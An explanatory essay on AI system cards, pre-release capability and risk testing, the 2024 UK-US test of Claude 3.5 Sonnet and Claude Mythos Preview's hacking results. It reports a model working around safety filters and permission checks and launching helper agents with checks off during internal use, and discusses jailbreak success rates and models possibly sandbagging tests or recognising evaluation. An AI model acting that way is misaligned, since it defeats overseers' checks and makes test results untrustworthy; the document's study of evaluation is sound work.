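# Publishing AI capability and risk assessments before release, and the danger of reading them as safety guarantees

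## What developers publish before a release and what readers take it to mean

Companies that build powerful AI models test them before release for useful abilities and for dangerous ones, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Government institutes and outside organisations run some of these tests. Developers publish part of the results, usually in a long document released with the model. They did this voluntarily for years, but as of 2026 California law requires it of some developers.

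Published test results matter even to people who may never use the model, because they can be an early sign of its effects on society. If a model can do a certain job or carry out a certain kind of attack in the laboratory, people will probably soon see the same thing outside it. But someone who sees two hundred pages of tests may well conclude that the model is safe, though tests cannot establish that.

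### From the end of training to the system card

Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is a good example of the process because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it describes the steps in order. Anthropic saved copies of the model, which it calls snapshots, at several points during training. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers want this version because refusals hide ability. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test, however much it knows about them.

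Developers first run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, whether or not it would do them in use. In two of Anthropic's tests, a model had to write a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A success therefore shows that the model can do at least this much, and perhaps more with better elicitation.

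Testers also examine safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, which many documents call mitigations. These include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous exchanges, and limits on who gets access. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals and filters. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak in the version for general use. It also reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

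A risk assessment is the company's judgement of how likely and how severe harm from the model is, based on its test scores, its safeguards and some assumptions about users. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known chemical or biological weapon. The company treated the model as if it could, applied the matching protections, and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

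The rules for that decision come from the developer's safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets out capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, procedures for detecting when a model reaches them, and plans for responding. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations got Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters.

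The last document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Google and some others still use the older name, model card. Anthropic's is more than 210 pages long and covers seven areas, including hacking skill and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outside testers, known as third-party evaluators. One of them, the research organisation METR, had findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's ability to automate AI research posed a low risk.

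A model can do things its developer did not want before the public has heard of it. According to the card, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos 5.1 before its release. Monitoring of this internal use caught rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic interprets these cases as the model trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

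### Measurement, judgement and assurance

A system card contains several kinds of statement that look similar. Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 12. That result is a measurement, and anyone with the same model, tasks and tools could check it by repeating the test.

"The risk of serious cyberattacks using this model is low" is a judgement. It rests partly on the 12 out of 40 result, but also on views about which attackers matter, how well the filters will hold, and how closely the test tasks resemble real networks. Two competent people who agree on the result can therefore disagree about the risk. Some of the inputs are little better than informed guesses, as developers occasionally admit. In a safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly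 uncertain" because there is so little history to draw on.

Anyone who says "the model is safe to release" has chosen a standard for "safe enough" and is giving an assurance that the model meets it. A proper safety assurance specifies the use it covers and includes evidence. Its most developed form is the safety case, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes as a structured argument that an AI system is safe.

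A journalist on deadline could easily misreport the imaginary card. Twelve out of 40 means that the model failed 28 tasks. "Failed most hacking tests" becomes "cannot hack", and the headline reads "New AI cleared as safe". No number has been made up, but the story leaves out the judgement that links the test results to the conclusion, and everything a reader would need to question it. Going from "failed" to "cannot" is also a mistake because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find how to elicit the ability.

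News headlines can make a risk assessment sound like an assurance. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. Android Central headlined its report *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The critical rating appears directly underneath, so a careful reader is unlikely to be misled, but "in check" is an assurance and many people read only headlines. OpenAI was more guarded in the system card, acknowledging that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, limits what the alignment results can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

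Developers, like journalists, simplify test results. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that developers reduce the results to scorecards and labels before anyone outside sees them. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because that was its highest score in any category. Only persuasion scored that high. Samadi worries that readers remember the label and forget the method behind it. Developers also issue assurances. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, most people saw only the announcement's assurance that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". The detailed evaluation was in the system card and a separate risk report.

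### From a two-page label to a legal duty

The model card began as something like a product label. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a January 2019 conference, proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to every model they release. The record would state who built the model, its intended and unsuitable uses, and how well it worked for different groups of people. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part about unsuitable uses. The paper included example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

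When model cards were first proposed, the concern was mostly error and bias. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems already in use made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. A model card with results broken down by group could have shown the problem sooner. So people hoped for early warning from the start, though of a much narrower kind of harm.

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 helped set the present form of these documents, which had been labels for users and now also became part of the case for a release. Samadi notes that OpenAI used the card to explain why it was releasing a model with known risks, and that OpenAI warned readers the card was not comprehensive.

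In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to develop AI safely and transparently, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations went further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, committed them to publish a safety framework, assess risks before deployment, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

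Companies promised transparency but could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were then supposed to share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitments named no one to check whether companies used this exception fairly. They still had an effect. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others alongside the earlier ones.

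The promises have since begun to turn into law. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a frontier model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was arguing that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

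### An uneven record

The documents developers publish vary widely in length. In April 2025, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, was six pages long, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published the following month, was 124. By September 2026, long documents were common. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

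A card's length helps readers less than one might expect. Campsie and colleagues found the cards very hard to compare because developers test different things, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may run it with different tools or settings. Some cards mainly cover capabilities, while others mainly cover safety. A policymaker who reads two cards in full could still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

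Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was also late. On 9 April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without one, despite its earlier promises. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, and in it Google postponed the detailed technical report. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The delay is now harder to see because Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, shows 27 June 2025 beside Gemini 2.5 Pro, the date of a later update.

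Google did better with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". General access opened on 13 October, which is also the date the index gives for the card. Google's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared that month, with sections on elicitation and outside testing.

Developers sometimes release a model without publishing any safety document. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. This is the norm in China. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and could match published safety results to just 31 of them.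 Only nine of those had results out by launch. The count starts two years before GPT-4's system card, so the share is lower than it would be for recent models alone, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private.

Claims that a card is missing need checking too. Campsie and colleagues wrote that Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first Grok model with any extensive card. Whether this is true depends on what counts as extensive, because xAI published cards for earlier models. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) dates from August 2025 at the latest, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, covers malicious use, loss of control, and skills relevant to weapons, hacking and manipulation.

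### Who reads these documents

Mitchell and colleagues correctly expected cards to have many kinds of reader. Customers want to know whether a model suits their purpose and where it will fail. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms had relied on a few such tools, with almost no public test results. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, welcomed the card because people who run such a system can use it well only if they know how it performs.

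Researchers want enough detail about the method to judge a result or repeat it. Rival developers want numbers to compare with their own. Anthropic, for example, took most of the figures for competing models in its Mythos 5.1 card from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards. Legislators want to know whether companies keep their promises, as the British letter shows, and whether the law needs to change.

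Few members of the public will read 30,000 words about a model, but many would like to know whether it can do their job or help a criminal rob them. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical that tests can prove a model safe, but still think they can give early warning of such abilities. Most of the public will hear about the results from a headline or a launch announcement, where a measurement is most easily mistaken for an assurance. Any published assessment therefore raises two questions: what does it tell society early enough to be useful, and what stops people from taking it for a guarantee?

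## The 2024 UK-US test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the limits of a test result

In autumn 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is far behind today's, but the test is still a good example of which conclusions a test result can and cannot support. The institutes described their methods in detail and told readers on the first page of their report not to treat the results as a verdict on safety.

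### What the institutes tested

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to the British government's request to test their models before release, but nobody had decided what access officials would get. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the officials first wanted the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which would have allowed a deeper inspection. The companies refused, and the officials settled for testing the models on the companies' own servers. In return the companies agreed not to log the tests, since some researchers worried that a company that could see the tests could adjust its model to pass. Access is still voluntary. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing for the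 first time in September 2026.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had the model for "a limited period". They first ran a practice set of tasks, fixed the prompts and tools that were holding the model back, and then ran the full set. Which tests are possible depends on the time available. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that automated tests take a few days, while the most thorough work, such as trials with human participants, can take several weeks.

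Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. The public did not see them until 19 November, four weeks after the release.

The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. For comparison, they ran many of the same tests on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and used human results where they had them. In the hacking tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The main scores outside biology and safeguards are listed below.

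| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving machine learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

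Some of these gaps are only one task. At apprentice level (one to three years in the profession), 36% is five of 14 tasks and 29% is four. On the 40 public challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. None of the 13 had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, while the hardest challenge in the set had taken a team about 25 hours.

The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, which PhD-level experts had also answered. The model did much worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could write and run programs. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

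To test the new model's safeguards, UK testers reused an attack prompt they had developed against the older Sonnet, without changing it. The prompt got the new model to comply with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. The testers concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

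### No certificate

The institutes warned readers not to treat their findings as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version in a few areas, at one point in time. They expected users to find better ways to use the model and get around its safeguards than the institutes had. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to have a human do it, so someone with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. Their next joint report, on OpenAI's o1 that December, put the limitations under a separate heading (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

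The UK institute had taken this position from early on. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, said that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'" and expressed the hope that evaluations would work as an early warning system. UK AISI's *Early lessons* called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. This leaves open the possibility that tests could one day certify a model if the science improves.

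The Center for AI Policy took the joint report as a warning, writing in *Bio risks and broken guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions". The safeguards had failed so plainly that it would have been hard to read the full report as proof that the model was safe. Someone who saw only "significantly below human experts" in the biology summary could more easily have made that mistake.

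### What a test can establish

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the US, published their paper on the limits of evaluations in December 2024, a month after the joint report. They begin with a strength of tests, which is that a model's success at a task sets a lower bound on its abilities. No later finding will change that bound. Anyone planning defences against the upgraded Sonnet had to assume that it could solve at least those 13 challenges.

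A lower bound on what a model can do is enough for early warning about misuse and effects on jobs, and it gives governments a common set of facts for debating regulation, even if the model's upper limit is unknown.

Showing that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, however, requires an upper bound on that ability, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot supply one. Their best example is from cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google researchers on Project Naptime then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was therefore not an upper bound on what the model could do.

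The joint test had milder problems of the same kind. The model's scores rose after the UK testers fixed faults in the Python tool they had given it. They also tried only one design of agent, the software that lets a model take a series of actions. But more effort doesn't always raise scores much. The US testers let the model exchange up to 100 messages per hacking challenge, and found that a limit of 50 would have lowered its success rate by less than 1%, so a limit above 100 would probably have gained little.

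Even a well-run test can go out of date because people keep developing new tools and training methods after a model's release. A model can also learn a missing step from the instructions or examples in a prompt, so one that fails each part of a dangerous task in testing might still succeed later with better instructions.

Testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses for a model. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without refusals and the chance to train a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Professional testers can probably outdo an amateur criminal, but a government with specialists, money and months to spend might outdo the testers, who often have to finish before a release date.

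Testers can also look only for dangers they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genetic data, that identifies a biological threat no human has considered. Some known dangers go untested too. In the joint test, the UK institute left out three of the nine areas of hacking skill it had listed: social engineering, malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure.

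Barnett and Thiergart are most pessimistic about models that might act against their developers' wishes. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which would be easier if it could tell that it was being tested. Developers hope that weaker versions of a dangerous ability will appear first and give them time to prepare, but the weaker and dangerous versions could appear together, or the dangerous one could appear between two rounds of testing. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations "should not be mistaken for guarantees of safety". They recommend that developers commit to halting well before the level they believe is dangerous, and that outside auditors get the same access as the developer's own staff. But they admit that they have no adequate answer to how to make AI systems safe.

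They are right that a failed test does not prove inability, but I would not conclude that all failed tests are equally weak evidence.

 

When the upgraded Sonnet failed a difficult UK hacking task called "My Place", a tester gave it hints. The model had found two of the task's three flaws, but even with help it showed no sign of being able to exploit the central cryptographic flaw. Failure despite expert help is better evidence that a model can't do a task than a single unaided failure.

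### Putting numbers on a clean result

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests, chosen independently of one another, and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A popular model may get a million such requests, and a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

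Small tests leave far more uncertainty. In the joint test, the upgraded Sonnet failed all eight tasks on planning and carrying out cyberattacks that were rated at apprentice level or above. By the same formula, it might still solve up to about 31% of similar tasks. The UK institute sensibly drew no strong conclusions from these results.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often the weaker assumption. People who want harmful answers look for wording that works and then share it. In one UK test of the upgraded Sonnet as an agent, the model complied with 12.9% of harmful tasks when testers asked directly and with 84.4% when they put the requests into a simple attack template, a rate that no number of direct requests would have revealed.

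A different calculation applies when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the ability, so the chance for any one of them is 20% before testing. A test that detects the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. The other 800 models also get clean results, so 40 of the 840 models with clean results have the ability, or about 5%. If the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, it misses 120, and 120 of the 920 models with clean results have the ability, or about 13%.

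Either test would lead to the same sentence in a system card, "we found no evidence of this capability", even though the risk has fallen to a quarter of what it was in one case and by only about a third in the other. A report must therefore include the test's sensitivity, meaning how often it would catch the capability in a model that has it. A second test helps less if it has the same blind spots. Two independent tests that each catch the capability 40% of the time would bring the risk down to about 8%, but if both miss the same models because they use the same poor tools, the risk stays at 13%.

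Nobody can know a test's sensitivity exactly, because that would require knowing which models have the ability. But testers can report what it depends on, including the tools, the number of attempts, any extra training, and how their effort compared with a likely attacker's. Many researchers omit these details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about a model is only a claim about one test set-up.

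Developers' policies can be vague about this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers. The developer had promised to take attackers' resources into account, but had not explained what resources it assumed they would have.

### Whether failing an easy test still reassures

The calculations also support replying to Barnett and Thiergart that a clean result is still evidence, since even the weak test lowered the estimated risk from 20% to 13%. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, makes a stronger version of this point about biological weapons. Most tests are much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails the easier task is "probably safe", but nobody yet knows whether a model that passes is dangerous.

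Righetti imagines a developer running harder and harder tests without reaching a decision. First, a model matches biology PhD students on difficult written questions. But building a weapon also takes practical skill, so experts test whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. If it can, sceptics point out that a beginner may not know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. The developer then tests beginners in a real laboratory, and that test draws objections too. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

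The proposed remedy is to design the convincing test first. Righetti describes a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each gets $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. The trial would be expensive, but either a pass or a fail would be informative.

Righetti's argument for reassurance assumes that the model fails because the task is too hard for it, but Barnett and Thiergart's main point is that a model may fail for other reasons. Righetti partly concedes this in a footnote, acknowledging that the human experts in the laboratory troubleshooting study could use tools and the models could not. In the joint test, access to tools moved the upgraded Sonnet from below the experts to above them on sequence questions. A model's failure on an easier test is therefore reassuring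 only if the testers seriously tried to help it pass.

Models now fail fewer of these tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments", in which a model is considered safe because it cannot do something dangerous, would fail within a year. These arguments have largely failed for the strongest models, such as Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons and, on hacking, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute tested before release.

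Righetti's reasoning still holds for smaller models and for the hard tasks that the best models still fail. But the best models pass most of the easier tests, and passing proves little, so developers must then rely on safeguards. Failing a capability test is reassuring when the task is easier than causing the real harm. When testers fail to break a safeguard in two weeks, however, the result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

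### The model and the products built on it

*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that these tests examine the wrong thing, because testing a model reveals very little about the safety of a product built on it. When regulators test a drug or a car engine, they know roughly how people will use it. But a language model may end up in a homework helper, a bank's customer service or a doctor's surgery, and its safety there depends on the users, the instructions it gets, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

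Products also change when a company adds a tool, trains the model further or alters its filters, and even small changes can have unpredictable effects or undo safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which officials test one version and the public gets another. It also thought testing would achieve little unless governments could block a release. Its longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and concluded that evaluations need support from other measures, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) found that auditors still mostly test models in isolation or treat finished applications as black boxes.

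The joint test supports part of this objection. The US and UK testers examined the safeguards built into the model and noted that a developer can also prevent misuse with measures outside the model, which they did not assess. A product might therefore be safer than the model's jailbreak results suggest, or more dangerous if it gives the model access to tools or private data that the testers did not provide.

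The objection has less force against tests for the most extreme kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the model directly, with whatever tools work best, instead of waiting for a company to build a suitable app, so a test of the model itself is close to the real situation. But a virology score is almost useless to a hospital choosing an AI system to help its nurses decide which patients to see first. The hospital needs to know how often the version it is buying misses a patient who cannot wait, and whether the nurses notice when it does.

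## Claude Mythos Preview and what early publication told the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without making the model generally available, and the company noted that its safety framework had not required the restriction. The card let outsiders learn about the model's capabilities before potential attackers could use it.

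### The hacking results

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) each ran tests. The table shows the main results, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, for comparison where possible.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts each (Anthropic) | 100% | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024: 32.5% of all 40 |
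| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, one attempt each (Anthropic) | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
| Expert-level hacking tasks (UK) | 73% | No model could complete them before April 2025 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps (UK) | 3 of 10 attempts completed, 22 steps on average | Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average |
| Simulated attack on industrial control systems (UK) | Not completed | |

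The perfect score on the first test mainly means that the test has become too easy. Anthropic no longer considers it informative and has turned to real software instead. In one test, the company gave the model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed, and asked it to turn a crash into an attack that could read and copy a secret. Opus 4.6 had managed a similar task only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably over 250 trials, though nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a second layer of defence, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

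The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows that the UK network test also had limits. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to carry out an attack that they estimated would take a human 20 hours to complete. Nobody defended the network, and the testers did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

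These results are lower bounds because performance was still rising at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The failure on industrial systems was weak evidence of inability because the model got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT sections.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the company network attack could be luck, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The industrial result is more telling, because the earlier version had failed that attack in April. Any reassurance power station operators took from that failure was out of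 date about five weeks later.

### The organisations with access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks when the public first heard of the project.

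In those weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws that developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running that system just by connecting to it. Anthropic described flaws like this one only after the maintainers had fixed them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that the two match.

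By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The main delays now came from checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

### How a test result becomes an early indicator

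An early indicator is a test result that shows a coming effect on society. The process usually starts in a laboratory, where a leading model can do something new but is expensive and available to few people. Other companies then reach the same level and prices fall. Eventually somebody may publish the weights of an equally able model, after which nobody can control who uses it. The ability appears in crime figures or hiring decisions only after criminals, customers and employers take it up in large numbers.

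People who understood the first result have until then to prepare. Software maintainers can search their own code for old flaws. Companies can install updates faster and limit the damage from one stolen password. Insurers can ask clients how quickly they fix known flaws and price policies accordingly. Employers can decide which staff to retrain, and legislators can hold hearings. An IT department can install an update in a day, but a hospital may take years to replace an old system.

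In its June update, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That is 8 to 14 months after the April system card. Anthropic benefits from seeming ahead, and it gave no separate figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

OpenAI, the closest rival, needed less time. By mid-May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded the UK institute's trend for hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in September, five months after the Mythos Preview card. It is therefore sensible for defenders to plan on six months from publication, though a cautious defender would assume less.

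The leading models also keep improving during the interval. In February 2026, the UK institute estimated that hacking ability, measured by the length of task a model can handle, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, leading models would handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months and 5.9 times as long after twelve. A company that prepares only for what Mythos Preview could do in April will not be ready for attackers using newer models.

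The weakest step in the argument is inferring real-world effects from test results. Real networks have people watching them, criminals may find it cheaper to keep tricking employees into giving up passwords, and defenders can use the same models. If the warning leads maintainers to fix the flaws in time and no wave of attacks comes, it will look like a false alarm, so counting attacks afterwards isn't enough to judge it.

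### What the results indicate about work

The card also contains early evidence about jobs, mostly from inside Anthropic. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic nonetheless estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of its research, partly because researchers still need computing power to test ideas at scale.

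Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of research this way would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain that staff felt they had. If the pace of research grows as a fixed power *e* of productivity, then 40ᵉ = 2, which makes *e* about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then multiply the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3, which is a speedup of about 30%.

Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. But the problem was well defined and the model could quickly check whether an idea worked, which is rarely true of a whole job. The testers also saw the model misjudge which ideas were good and draw overconfident conclusions. Anthropic found that the model was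 not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

In the first weeks, some staff reported that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

An employer can reasonably conclude from this that tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers will change first. Staffing needs are much harder to predict. In Project Glasswing, for example, AI took over much of the search for flaws, which immediately created a shortage of people to check and fix them.

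### What followed, and what caused it

The first official reaction came on the day of publication, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered bank chiefs at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on television. The warning probably resulted from private briefings, since officials are unlikely to have arranged the meeting in response to a document that came out the same day. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection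 of those discussions".

Most of the patching did not depend on publication either, because the model found the flaws and Anthropic and its partners reported them to the maintainers. Publication mattered more to people outside those groups. The IT manager of a small hospital, with no contacts at Anthropic or the Treasury, could learn from the card and the UK tests that old flaws were about to become much easier to find. It is hard to say how many such people acted on it.

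*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Claude Mythos Preview's reported abilities prompted the Trump administration to consider, for the first time, government review of AI models before release. A draft order in May reportedly provided for a voluntary 90-day review. According to the law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico, the White House withdrew it after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

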